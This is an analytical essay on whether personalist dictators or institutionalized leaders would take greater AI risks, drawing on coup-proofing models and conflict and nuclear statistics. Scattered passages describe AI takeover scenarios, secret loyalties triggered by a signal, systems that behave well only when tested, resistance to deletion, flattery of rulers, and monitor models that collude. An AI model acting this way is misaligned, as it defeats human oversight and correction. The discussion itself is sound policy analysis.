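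A leader with four years left under a term limit will certainly be gone by then. If such a leader cared only about harm during the term, they would give the later loss no weight, which is less than either dictator gives it. But most politicians also care about what happens after they leave office, such as whether their party wins again and how historians judge them. If these concerns preserve half the weight of the later loss, the term-limited leader counts it as 12.5 and holds back. If they preserve only 30 percent, the leader counts it as 7.5 and goes ahead. A dictator may have similar concerns, especially one who hopes to pass power to a son or daughter. The comparison therefore depends on how much each leader cares about the future after leaving office, which a constitution does not determine.

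Safe retirement makes leaders less desperate and also gives them a longer personal stake in the future. An elected leader who retires safely could still die in an AI catastrophe ten years later, and so has a selfish reason to prevent it. A ruler who expects his successors to kill him has a weaker reason, since he may not live to see the catastrophe.

These results depend on the danger being distant. If it is two years away, the two dictators weight it at about 0.90 and 0.72, and both refuse the same programme. The term-limited leader, who would still be in office, would also refuse it. Differences in time horizon matter much less if dangerous systems arrive soon and leaders know it.

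### An AI programme with early gains and late dangers

Gambling for resurrection requires a policy that can rescue the leader in time. Research that takes three years to produce results won't help a ruler who may fall within months. The models therefore apply best to hasty use of AI that already exists, such as putting poorly tested systems in charge of weapons during a losing war or of surveillance during an uprising. They apply less well to long-term development, unless the ruler foresees a slow decline and expects AI to reverse it.

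Delayed harm also weakens the restraint on institutionalized leaders. In the table, the insecure institutionalized leader refrained from gambling because failure would reduce the value of retirement from 40 to −20. Suppose the gamble is instead a rushed AI programme with a 0.3 chance of producing a boom that saves the leader. If no boom comes, voters remove the leader before any harm appears, and the leader still has a comfortable retirement. The programme is then worth 58 to the leader, against 46 for caution, so the leader approves it. Voters who judge by results, as in Downs and Rocke's model, would see mostly good results until it was too late to prevent the harm.

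Elections could still restrain such a leader if voters punished risk-taking before it caused harm. Voters would need to learn of failed safety tests or near misses before the next election, and to care about them. This is possible under institutionalized rule, but the models give no reason to expect it. A party whose members plan to stay in politics for another 20 years may restrain the leader better than the electorate would, because those members will have to answer for the harm when it comes.

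Security has opposing effects on an entrenched personalist ruler's willingness to take risks. Expecting a long reign gives him reason to avoid dangers that may be years away, but having loyal supporters makes him less afraid of failure. Loyal support probably matters more for lesser AI failures, which he could expect to survive politically, as Saddam Hussein survived his defeat in Kuwait. The long expected reign should matter more for a loss of control over AI, if he believes it could happen while he still rules.

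## Models of coup-proofing: would a ruler fear AI as a rival?

Dictators depend on armed subordinates who could remove them. Political scientists have modeled how rulers handle that danger, and the models imply two possible reactions to AI. A ruler might want AI because it could replace soldiers and officials who may disobey, but he might also fear that the AI, or the people who run it, could grow strong enough to replace him.

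### Guards who can overthrow the ruler

Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces and the elite so that nobody can organize the ruler's removal, which often makes them less competent. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia relied on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and created several security agencies with overlapping duties that constantly watched one another. These rulers also encouraged expertise in the regular army, so coup-proofing does not always require keeping soldiers incompetent. But it uses up resources, and Quinlivan lists reduced military power among its consequences.

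Erica De Bruin's research, introduced in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, found that coups succeed less often against rulers who balance the army with presidential guards and militarized police. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing* used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that sophisticated coup-proofing only gave rulers more time. Their risk of falling to a coup remained high, so even a careful ruler has a reason to want guards who cannot turn on him.

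A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) dispute the usual view that rulers keep their armies weak unless they face a serious outside threat. They argue that this view is flawed because officers who seize power must then defeat the state's enemies themselves.

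Suppose officers value ruling at 100, loyal service at 40, and a failed coup or a foreign conquest at zero. A coup would succeed 60 percent of the time. With no foreign enemy, a coup is worth 60 to them, so they attempt it. If there is an enemy, the country has an 80 percent chance of repelling it when united, but only 50 percent when weakened by a coup. Loyalty is then worth 32 and a coup 30, so the officers stay loyal. This result depends on the coup weakening the country's defences. If the chance of repelling the enemy were 80 percent either way, a coup would be worth 48 and the officers would attempt it.

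A foreign threat may give an AI system less reason to stay loyal than it gives military officers. Officers lose everything if the enemy wins, but a conquest would matter to an AI system with its own goals only if the conqueror was likely to shut it down or obstruct those goals.

Soldiers can also betray a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising, and Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the ruler. An AI company also has little motive, because its data centres would be just as useful to the next government.

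Some regimes avoid much of this trouble by sharing power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded in rebellion are unusually durable. They attribute this to deals between the leader and military commanders, who believe each other's promises because they fought together. The Chinese Communist Party came to power this way, but the veterans of that rebellion are long dead, and most members of Xi's military commission have fallen from power. No ruler has a comparable history with a technology executive, let alone an AI system.

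### Why able subordinates are dangerous

Rulers must also decide how capable their subordinates should be. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) model a dictator who hires a minister who may later join a plot. A competent minister serves the dictator better but is also better at judging when a plot would succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows why a competent minister can be more dangerous to a ruler than a mediocre one. The ruler is weak half the time, when a plot has a 90 percent chance of success, and strong the other half, when it has a 10 percent chance. The minister's payoff is 50 for staying loyal, 100 for a successful plot and −100 for a failed one, so plotting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. A mediocre minister cannot tell when the ruler is weak, so he sees an average chance of 50 percent and never plots, while a competent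 minister can tell and plots when the ruler is weak.

Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially vulnerable ones, sacrifice competence for loyalty. Incentives do not remove this trade-off, because subordinates may doubt that the ruler will deliver a promised reward, and a ruler who has fallen cannot punish anyone.

The same logic applies to an AI system with its own goals. A weak system might behave well only because it cannot recognize an opportunity to betray the ruler, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. A ruler who took this seriously would prefer older, weaker systems that his engineers understood better. This is probably the best theoretical support for the prediction that personalist rulers would hold AI back. The argument fails if engineers can train a system to be both highly capable and reliably obedient, or if the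 ruler believes they can.

### AI as a replacement for people who might disobey

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power, or keeping it illegally, has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign, leak or delay. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without them. The report warns of AI systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that others cannot detect, and a few people gaining exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

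For a personalist ruler, openly loyal AI would remove the last informal check, the chance that subordinates might not carry out his orders. In selectorate theory's terms, it would shrink the winning coalition, perhaps to a few engineers. Such AI could also tempt elected leaders. With an obedient AI workforce in the ministries and the army, an elected leader could ignore a court ruling that officials would otherwise have enforced, and institutionalized rule could become personalist. Nuclear weapons have attracted rulers who distrust their generals because they provide strength against foreign enemies without a larger army, and AI might attract such rulers for the same reason.

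Autocrats who use AI still need people to carry out their orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that enforcement still depends on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. Even in China, control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They also cite monitoring data showing that incidents of public dissent have kept rising as digital surveillance has deepened.

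Surveillance also makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. The problem is severe for coups because plotters are so rare that even an accurate system can flag mostly loyal officers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting, and an AI system flags 90 percent of the plotters and 1 percent of the loyal officers. It will flag 18 plotters and about 100 loyal officers. A ruler who purges them all gives the remaining loyal officers a reason to plot before they are flagged too.

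Repression also makes data less reliable. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) excerpts research in which AI censored Chinese text less accurately where there had been more prior censorship and repression, because frightened people hide their opinions. Accuracy fell further during crises, when a ruler most needs to know what people think. The experiment predates today's much more capable models, which may lose less accuracy, but greater capability helps only if people's hidden opinions still affect what they say or do.

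These limits mostly apply to AI that watches people, whereas Davidson and colleagues write about AI that replaces them, including in the use of force. So the two arguments are partly about different periods. Lian's objection is a good guide to what a ruler can do with AI now, but it will weaken if armed drones and robots come to need few human operators. For now, a ruler who cuts his security forces because AI has made them more efficient will depend more on each person who remains.

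AI can also strengthen a ruler by changing who is rich. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, argues that new sources of wealth let leaders bring in new allies and weaken established elites. Kaire's example is China, where one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state there has also promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the new AI elite owes its success to Xi, it could become an alternative base of support. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

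The argument suggests that an AI boom might meet more resistance in dictatorships where party or military elites can still restrain the leader, because those elites have reason to oppose a boom that would enrich his new friends. They might slow AI down to protect their own positions, but they could just as well demand a share of the profits.

### AI as a rival

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known case that dictators should fear AI, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in interviews about it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he observes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. He concludes that a dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a subordinate far more powerful than himself.

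Part of the argument is about punishment. Stalin kept people in line through fear of the Gulag and of what would happen to their families. In GZERO's *Why the world isn't fair*, Harari asks, "How do you terrorize an AI?" Veitch (2025) makes a similar point about law in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI and that authoritarian states are as exposed as democratic ones.

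Rulers can also control subordinates by means other than terror. Engineers can copy an AI system, give the copy a thousand staged chances to disobey, and retrain the original if the copy fails, none of which Stalin could do with a general. If these methods worked well, an AI would be easier to control than any general, but they are still unreliable. A highly capable system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Threats may also affect an AI, because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid deletion, which would stop it from achieving that goal. The threat of deletion might make it cautious, but it might equally make it resist being switched off.

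Harari also argues that an AI could gain power more easily by manipulating a dictator than by manipulating a US president. Even if it had learned to manipulate the president, it would still have to get past Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship, Harari says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, it would need to manipulate only one paranoid individual. Some courtiers ruled through an emperor by controlling what he heard, and an AI system that filtered a ruler's reports could do the same. If it were trained to please him, it would also flatter him, as people around him already do.

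The comparison with democracy is less one-sided than Harari suggests. An alarmed dictator could order a system shut down that night, with no court or shareholder to object, while a democratic government might spend months in litigation. But speed helps only a ruler who finds out in time, and he may be relying for his information on the system he needs to worry about. The checks Harari lists would also do little against an AI that escaped control inside a private company and never needed the president's help. These arguments all rest on an analogy with emperors and courtiers, and no AI system has yet held such a position under any government.

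A ruler may fear the people behind an AI more than the AI itself. Of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe, a ruler should fear secret loyalties most. An engineer, a company head or a foreign intelligence service might train a system to obey the ruler until it received a signal, and then to act for somebody else. A single act of tampering could turn a whole AI-run guard against the ruler at once, whereas someone plotting with human guards has to recruit officers one by one and risks betrayal each time.

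### Which fear is stronger

A ruler considering AI guards has to compare them with the guards he already has. Suppose his officers have a 6 percent chance of overthrowing him in any year. An AI-run security force would cut this to 2 percent but add a 3 percent yearly chance that the system itself takes control for good. His total risk falls from 6 to 5 percent, so he installs it. Everyone else is much worse off, because a coup would have replaced one ruler with another, while an AI takeover would mean that the whole country, and perhaps the world, permanently loses control.

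A more secure ruler would refuse the AI. If his officers posed a risk of only 2 percent and AI again cut it by two-thirds, his total risk would rise to about 3.7 percent. The decision depends on whether the ruler distrusts the AI more than he distrusts his generals. The dictators who most fear their subordinates can therefore be the most eager to adopt AI, even though that fear is supposed to make them wary of it.

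The comparison assumes that a coup and a loss of control over the AI would be equally bad for the ruler. A ruler who expected comfortable exile after a coup but death after losing control of the AI would demand a larger reduction in risk before accepting AI guards. Leaders under institutionalized rule face little danger of a coup, so they gain less from AI guards, although they may still want AI to get around a party or a court.

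### Whether a wary ruler would make AI safer

A ruler who is still wary of AI will take precautions that depend on what he fears. If he fears what citizens might read, he will order censorship, which may increase his reliance on AI. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how powerful AI systems now support censorship in China. If he fears a technology company, he will put loyal people in charge of it. If he chooses them for loyalty over skill, as Egorov and Sonin would expect, the company may get worse at finding faults in its own systems.

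Outsiders easily confuse these motives. In the 2024 GZERO conversation, the interviewer suggested that China regulated AI so strictly partly because its leaders feared uncontrollable subordinates, and Harari agreed that they were "terrified". Some Chinese officials have publicly warned about losing control of AI, but fear of citizens or entrepreneurs could explain the strict rules equally well.

A ruler's demand for personal obedience overlaps with AI safety, because a system that reliably does what one person wants is still under human control, however badly that person uses it. To meet that demand, engineers would need to learn whether the system has hidden goals, whether it behaves differently when unobserved and whether it accepts being switched off. Engineers looking for secret loyalty to a rival minister might find a goal that nobody intended, so a paranoid ruler could end up funding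 research that protects everyone.

A ruler may stop fearing AI as a rival too early. A system that has obeyed every order for two years will seem trustworthy, and he may then dismiss the people who could have checked it. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who seizes power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems (those with goals their makers did not intend) to take power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. The same applies to a sitting ruler who replaces his human guards with AI.

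Effective oversight also needs people who can contradict the ruler. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Harari's *Nexus*, Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" partly because institutions able to regulate AI could also limit the ruler's own power. He presents this as a warning rather than a prediction.

A ruler's self-interest therefore coincides with safety only under fairly narrow conditions. He must believe that the AI itself, and not just its makers or users, could turn against him while he still rules, and the precaution must not give anyone else power over him. Keeping AI out of the command of weapons, using weaker systems, and delaying deployment all meet the second condition. These steps protect the ruler better than they protect everyone else, because a company in his country could still lose control of a powerful system built for commercial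 use.

A ruler could also coup-proof against AI by having systems from rival suppliers watch each other, as overlapping security agencies do. AI safety researchers have proposed using one model to monitor another, so the same measure would again serve both coup-proofing and safety. But rival agencies inform on each other because they compete for the ruler's favour, whereas AI systems trained in similar ways might share blind spots or cooperate.

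Safety and coup-proofing conflict most clearly over who may switch an AI system off. For safety, several people should be able to do it quickly and without asking permission, including engineers who notice a fault. But a ruler who relies on an AI guard would not want this, because anyone who can switch off the guard can help to overthrow him.

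## Statistics on war: which dictatorships start conflicts

In the models, an unchecked ruler has reasons both to take risks and to avoid them, and the models can't show which are stronger in practice. Most of the evidence about what rulers have done comes from militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states. There have been enough of these since 1945 for researchers to compare different kinds of dictatorship.

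In an early comparison in 2002, Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry reported that no two personalist dictatorships had gone to war with each other since 1945, and no two military regimes had either. This is weak evidence that such regimes avoid fighting each other, because war between any given pair of countries is rare and most dictatorships are too far apart to fight. In 2004 Peceny and Christopher Butler found that personalist dictators were more likely to start disputes than single-party regimes. They explained the difference with selectorate theory, since a ruling party is a larger coalition than a dictator's inner circle.

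### Weeks's comparison of four kinds of dictatorship

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks made three main predictions about the four types of dictatorship. Machines should start no more disputes than democracies, because party elites, like voters, can remove a leader whose war goes badly. Juntas should start more than either, because officers' training leads them to see force as a routine option and to distrust diplomacy. Bosses and strongmen should also start more than machines and democracies, because nobody can restrain them.

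The first prediction is the surprising one, because a leader might find it easier to persuade 20 officials than a whole electorate to go to war, especially as the officials will not be at the front. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online textbook that reworks Weeks's data, argues that elites may still be especially sensitive to other harms of war, such as economic decline.

Weeks tested the predictions on data from 1946 to 1999, using the answers that Geddes had collected from country specialists. Each observation covered one country, one possible target and one year, and the outcome was whether the country started a dispute with the target. Iraq's behaviour towards Kuwait in 1990 therefore counted separately from Kuwait's towards Iraq. Bosses and strongmen started significantly more disputes than democracies. Juntas also started more, but machines were no more belligerent than democracies,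 which suggests that the restraint does not depend on elections.

Weeks extended the work in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) debated the book with Weeks in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter's introduction concluded from this that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. If Xi now rules as a boss, the same statistics support a much more worrying forecast.

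### Three explanations that are hard to separate

Weeks's explanation has three parts, which match the preferences, insulation and information that make up risk appetite. Personalist systems select violent and ambitious leaders, who expect more from winning. These leaders can stay in power after a defeat, so they have less to lose from one. Advisers who owe the leader their positions do not object, so the leader overrates the chances of winning.

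The 2014 book also shows that machines were as likely to win wars as democracies, while bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to lose. Yet they were also far more likely to stay in office after losing, which is direct evidence that they were insulated from the political consequences of defeat.

The first is harder to interpret, because a poor record in war is only loosely related to a leader's appetite for risk. Suppose a leader who would fall after a defeat fights only with at least a 70 percent chance of victory, while one who would survive fights at 40 percent. The second will lose more often even if both judge their chances correctly. A leader whose advisers flatter him will also lose more often, because he misjudges his chances. Coup-proofing also weakens armies, as Alexander Downes notes in a review of the book, so some personalist rulers may lose wars that a better army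 would have won.

Weeks also used case histories. She cites Stalin's invasion of Finland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as examples of bosses taking risks that more accountable leaders would have avoided. Her example of a machine is North Vietnam, and Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, found her account of its leaders' long consultations during the Vietnam War persuasive. But Goemans points out in Reiter and colleagues that the explanations all make the same prediction for each type of regime. Machines should expect less from war, fear defeat more and judge the odds better, so their low rate of disputes does not show which of these matters.

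Researchers also disagree about whether insulation causes or prevents war. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans model leaders who bargain with a foreign rival. Leaders in the model will concede more to keep the peace when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when they would face a milder fate after losing it, which implies that secure leaders are less likely to go to war.

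Weeks argues that a boss can start a war because he would survive losing it, while Debs and Goemans argue that a secure leader can settle because he would survive giving way. A thoroughly entrenched ruler would survive either, so his choice depends on what he wants and believes. Such a ruler could also survive both a serious AI accident and a few years of lagging behind a rival's AI, so we cannot predict from his security alone whether he would rush AI development.

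*Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks 2015) gives the selection argument some support by connecting the aggressiveness of revolutionary states with revolutions that end in personalist rule. Leading a revolution is dangerous, so the leaders who survive are likely to be unusually willing to take risks. Xi, by contrast, rose through decades of party posts. If he is now a boss, the selection argument fits him less well than it fits Mao, though he could still be insulated or badly informed.

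### Disputes over the classification

The four types leave out much of the undemocratic world. Weisiger counts 627 country-years of machines in Weeks's data, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas, or 2,053 in all. Another 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes and 1,446 to other stable authoritarian governments. The last group includes Iran and the Gulf monarchies, which Weeks left unclassified because Geddes's data omitted them. Weisiger thinks some of these could plausibly count as machines, since Iran's clerics can hold leaders to account and a king's relatives can depose him, as Qatar's crown prince did to his father in 1995. Weeks agreed that later research should check whether such cases change the results.

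Weisiger also objects that more than 60 percent of the machine years belong to communist states, whose leaders may have avoided risky wars because their Marxism led them to believe history was on their side. A rough statistical check suggested instead that the peacefulness of machines came mainly from non-communist ones, such as Mexico and Tanzania. This counts against ideology as the explanation for Weeks's finding, but it also means that the finding is weaker for communist parties than for machines in general. China before Xi may therefore have been less restrained than the average machine.

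The results for juntas rest on only eight wars, of which juntas lost three. Imperial Japan fought four of the eight. Weisiger shows that if Japan's wars were counted differently, juntas would lose about as often as personalist regimes. Weeks accepts that the number of cases is small.

Downes questions whether civilian leaders in machines always control their armies. Under Japan's 1889 constitution, the army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, provoked a war there against the prime minister's orders. In 1967 Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into Sinai without consulting President Nasser, whom Weeks classifies as a strongman. Weeks replies that a regime's type depends on who can remove its leader, so Japan in 1937 was a junta even under a civilian prime minister. Weeks concedes that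 Egypt is a difficult case.

In Japan and Egypt, an organization created the danger by acting before its government had decided anything, as a private AI company might. A measure of how tightly colleagues restrain the leader would not capture that risk in either personalist or institutionalized regimes.

### When colleagues push a leader towards war

Weeks mostly treats the people who can remove a leader as a restraint on him, but Goemans argues that they can also push him to gamble. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38 percent left irregularly, and about three-quarters of those suffered severe punishment, usually exile. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who headed the Argentine junta that invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, could reasonably have feared that Admiral Jorge Anaya would overthrow him if he did not invade.

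Weeks argues that members of Argentina's junta had favoured war over the Falklands before they came to power, so fear was not what made them want it. Deposed leaders of similar juntas had typically escaped severe punishment, and Galtieri was imprisoned for the invasion only after democracy returned. Weisiger adds that the plan was less desperate than it looks now. Britain had said in secret talks that it would cede the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and retaking them would require a landing thousands of miles from home.

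Weeks's account of Galtieri's motives is probably the better one, but she and Goemans agree that he was responding to fellow officers who wanted the islands. The fact that he could be removed did not make him more careful. Institutionalized rule restrains a leader only from risks that the people around him dislike, so a party leadership or legislature that feared falling behind in AI could punish a leader for slowing down.

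### Kim's reanalysis

In *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, Kim (2016) repeated the comparison with a newer classification of regimes. Kim suspected that threats to a country's borders lead to both military rule and military disputes. Juntas were indeed two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival.

Kim's main test covers about 850,000 observations of the same kind as Weeks's, from 1946 to 2000. It uses a logit model, in which

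log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βₖ + controls.

Here p is the probability that a country starts a dispute with a given target that year, and βₖ is the coefficient for regime type k, with democracies set to zero. Raising e to the power βₖ gives the odds of starting a dispute as a multiple of a democracy's odds. For bosses in the simplest model, βₖ is 0.934, so the multiple is about 2.5. Kim's coefficients for all the types give the following multiples.

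| Regime type | Simplest model | Adjusted for rivalry and lasting differences between pairs of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Bosses remain the most belligerent in every version of the analysis. The extra belligerence of juntas and strongmen shrinks enough that it could be due to chance, which supports Kim's suspicion about dangerous borders.

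Some of Kim's results cast doubt on Weeks's claim that machines are as peaceful as democracies. Machines started significantly more disputes than democracies in all but the simplest of the 12 models that Kim ran on pairs of countries, including those that counted only the state trying to change the status quo as the initiator. Goemans had complained that treating every pair of countries as a separate observation exaggerates the amount of evidence, and Weeks had defended the method because distance, trade and shared interests vary by pair. When Kim counted each country once a year instead, machines were statistically indistinguishable from democracies and bosses still stood out. The claim about machines therefore remains uncertain, but the claim about bosses holds under both methods.

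In the adjusted model, strongmen do not stand out for starting disputes. They are as unchecked as bosses, so a lack of restraint alone does not seem enough to cause disputes. Monarchies start the fewest disputes, even though many have rulers whom no formal institution can remove. Kim suggests that royal families may share power through councils, which would make monarchies less personalist than they appear. This possibility matters when classifying the United Arab Emirates.

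The relevant comparison for China is between machines (institutionalized civilian regimes) and bosses (personalist civilian regimes). The adjusted estimates imply that bosses have about twice the odds of starting a dispute. Most of the evidence for this comes from differences between countries, so it is a weak guide to what happens when one country moves gradually from one type towards the other.

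In Kim's adjusted model, leaders' perception of another state as a threatening competitor multiplies the odds of a dispute with it by about 2.9, roughly the same effect as having a boss instead of a democracy. A second measure of rivalry has a far larger effect, but it defines rivals partly by their repeated disputes, so it is bound to predict more of them. The greater belligerence of bosses appeared only in disputes that were not about territory, and the kind of ruler made less difference in territorial disputes.

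*Checks and Balances* most directly challenges the idea that party colleagues restrain a leader. It combines Weeks's categories with an estimate of each leader's personal willingness to use force. The raw rates fit Weeks's result, with bosses and strongmen starting the most disputes and democracies among the fewest. But in machines, as under bosses, leaders more inclined to use force were much more likely to start a dispute, while in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes the leader's inclination made little difference. If the pattern is real, how careful a machine is depends on its leader. According to the chapter, however, the pattern could be an artifact, because its simple model leaves out the strategic circumstances that Weeks and Kim adjusted for. The finding is a reason to doubt that machines restrain their leaders, but it isn't enough to overturn Weeks's result.

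### From frequent disputes to a single catastrophe

Most militarized disputes are small. For example, a navy fires warning shots or a government moves troops to a border, and both sides later withdraw. Kim notes that many are minor incidents that no national leader explicitly authorized, although the main results held up in data restricted to uses of force and to international crises. A ruler who starts three times as many disputes as an elected leader may like probes that he can call off and still be very careful about anything that could destroy him.

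The inequality for risk appetite shows how leaders who differ in their willingness to start disputes could be equally cautious about a catastrophe. Suppose a dispute offers a gain worth 10 or a loss worth 10. A leader who bears the whole loss will accept up to a 50 percent chance of failure, and one who bears a third of it will accept up to 75 percent. If the possible loss is instead 990, and each leader would bear all of it because both would die, neither will accept more than a 1 percent chance of failure. If insulation from losses explains why bosses start disputes, their record is almost no evidence of how they would treat a danger of this kind.

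Selection and bad advice would still matter. A ruler who values success twice as highly would accept a risk of about 2 percent instead of 1, and bad advice could have the same effect. However, Weeks's selection argument is partly about a taste for violence, which has no obvious connection with tolerating an unpredictable machine, whereas ambition seems more likely to make a ruler accept that risk.

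A ruler can also learn from frequent disputes. Even if his advisers hide bad news, he will learn something when a border clash goes badly, and he can adjust before the next one. He could learn from minor AI failures in the same way, but only if somebody reports them and they resemble the failure that matters. An AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control would give him no such warning.

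The statistics apply much more directly to the use of AI in war, because no analogy between war and AI is needed. A government that starts more disputes has more occasions to put poorly tested AI in charge of weapons or to let it recommend when to escalate. By Kim's figures, a boss would face such occasions about three times as often as an elected leader in similar circumstances.

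## Statistics on nuclear weapons programmes

Statistics on nuclear weapons programmes offer the closest comparison to advanced AI. Governments want both technologies for security and status, both require scientists and a lot of money, and both could cause a catastrophe. Seeking the bomb is also a major, deliberate decision, whereas many militarized disputes are minor incidents. However, a bomb earns no revenue and has no goals of its own. The statistics also show which governments wanted the bomb, but not how carefully they would have handled it.

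### Which regimes seek the bomb

Until about 2010, most researchers agreed that regime type made little difference to whether a country sought nuclear weapons. Studies by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found no clear effect of democracy. Some researchers even suspected that democracy encourages nuclear programmes, because the bomb has been popular in countries such as India and France.

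Earlier studies of nuclear weapons programmes compared democracies with autocracies. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Way and Weeks argued that this comparison hides the effect of regime type because it groups personalist dictators with much more constrained ones. They scored each leader's personal control with eight yes-or-no questions. By this measure, Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but Nikita Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. They concluded that personalist regimes are substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons.

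The figures below come from Way and Weeks's 2012 draft, which covers 1946 to 2009. Experts disagree about which countries had a real weapons programme and when it began, so the draft uses two lists of programmes and their start dates. Singh and Way's list includes Egypt and Libya, while Jo and Gartzke's omits both but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia.

| Measure | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
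|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit under personalist rule, as a multiple of other regimes' odds (simplest model) | 11 | 25 |
| The same multiple, adjusted for military resources and income and leaving out the smallest economies | 5 | 6 |
| Yearly rate of starting a programme, as a multiple of other regimes' rate | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

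The adjusted odds suggest a much larger difference than the raw shares, partly because the model accounts for how long a country has gone without a programme, and countries that already have one usually continue. Suppose 2 percent of countries have a programme and continue it with a probability of 90 percent, while the rest start one with a probability of 1 percent. If personalist rule multiplies the odds by five in both groups, the probabilities rise to about 98 and 5 percent, but the overall share of countries with a programme rises only from 2.8 to 6.7 percent. The last row of the table is easier to interpret and more closely reflects who chooses to take the risk.

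Way and Weeks adjusted for the number of neighbouring countries rather than for a country's record of conflict, which most earlier researchers had adjusted for because threatened countries have more reason to want the bomb. Personalist rulers start more disputes, so that record is partly a result of personalist rule, and adjusting for it distorts the estimate of personalism's total effect. Way and Weeks compare this mistake to measuring how education affects earnings while holding occupation constant, even though education raises earnings partly by getting people into better-paid occupations.

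Replacing the number of neighbours with measures of rivalry or past disputes left the estimated effect of personalism at least as large. The disagreement with earlier studies therefore probably comes from how regimes were measured. Separating the other dictatorships from the democracies revealed no clear difference between those two groups, while personalist regimes still stood out.

### What 15 or 17 programmes can show

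Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so the analysis of when programmes start has only 17 cases under Singh and Way's dates and 15 under Jo and Gartzke's. Only four of its eight estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In the simplest version, personalist regimes are estimated to start programmes at 2.5 times the rate of other regimes, but the margin of error runs from slightly below the other regimes' rate to almost seven times that rate.

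To check whether one country was responsible for the result, Way and Weeks left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in turn. The result held each time, although this doesn't show what would happen without several of them at once. A few countries' histories clearly matter a great deal. The odds in the table fall from 11 to 5, and from 25 to 6, almost entirely because the economic data are missing for many observations, including the years after 2000, when Libya decided to give up its programme and North Korea's succeeded.

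Comparing each country only with itself over time comes closer to testing what happens when a country such as China becomes more personalist. The association remains, but with Singh and Way's dates the margin of error runs from about 3 to more than 100 times the odds, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Personalist rule and nuclear ambition could also share a cause. Kim suspects that dangerous borders explain the belligerence of military regimes, and they might explain this link too. Counting neighbours is a crude way to rule that out. Some of the effect may come from the kind of person who becomes a dictator, since Fuhrmann (2015) reports that former rebels are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons.

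The statistics also don't show that institutionalized governments refrain from building nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and India all built them as democracies, and the United States was the first to do so and is the only country to have used them in war. Fear of a rival's bomb was enough to start the American programme without an unchecked ruler.

### A weapon built by scientists

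A ruler who fears a coup may weaken his own army, which gives him a particular reason to want nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for Iraqi commanders to plan operations or train together. Way and Weeks argue that a nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less able to stage a coup. The argument is weaker once the bomb exists, because somebody has to guard it and be able to launch it.

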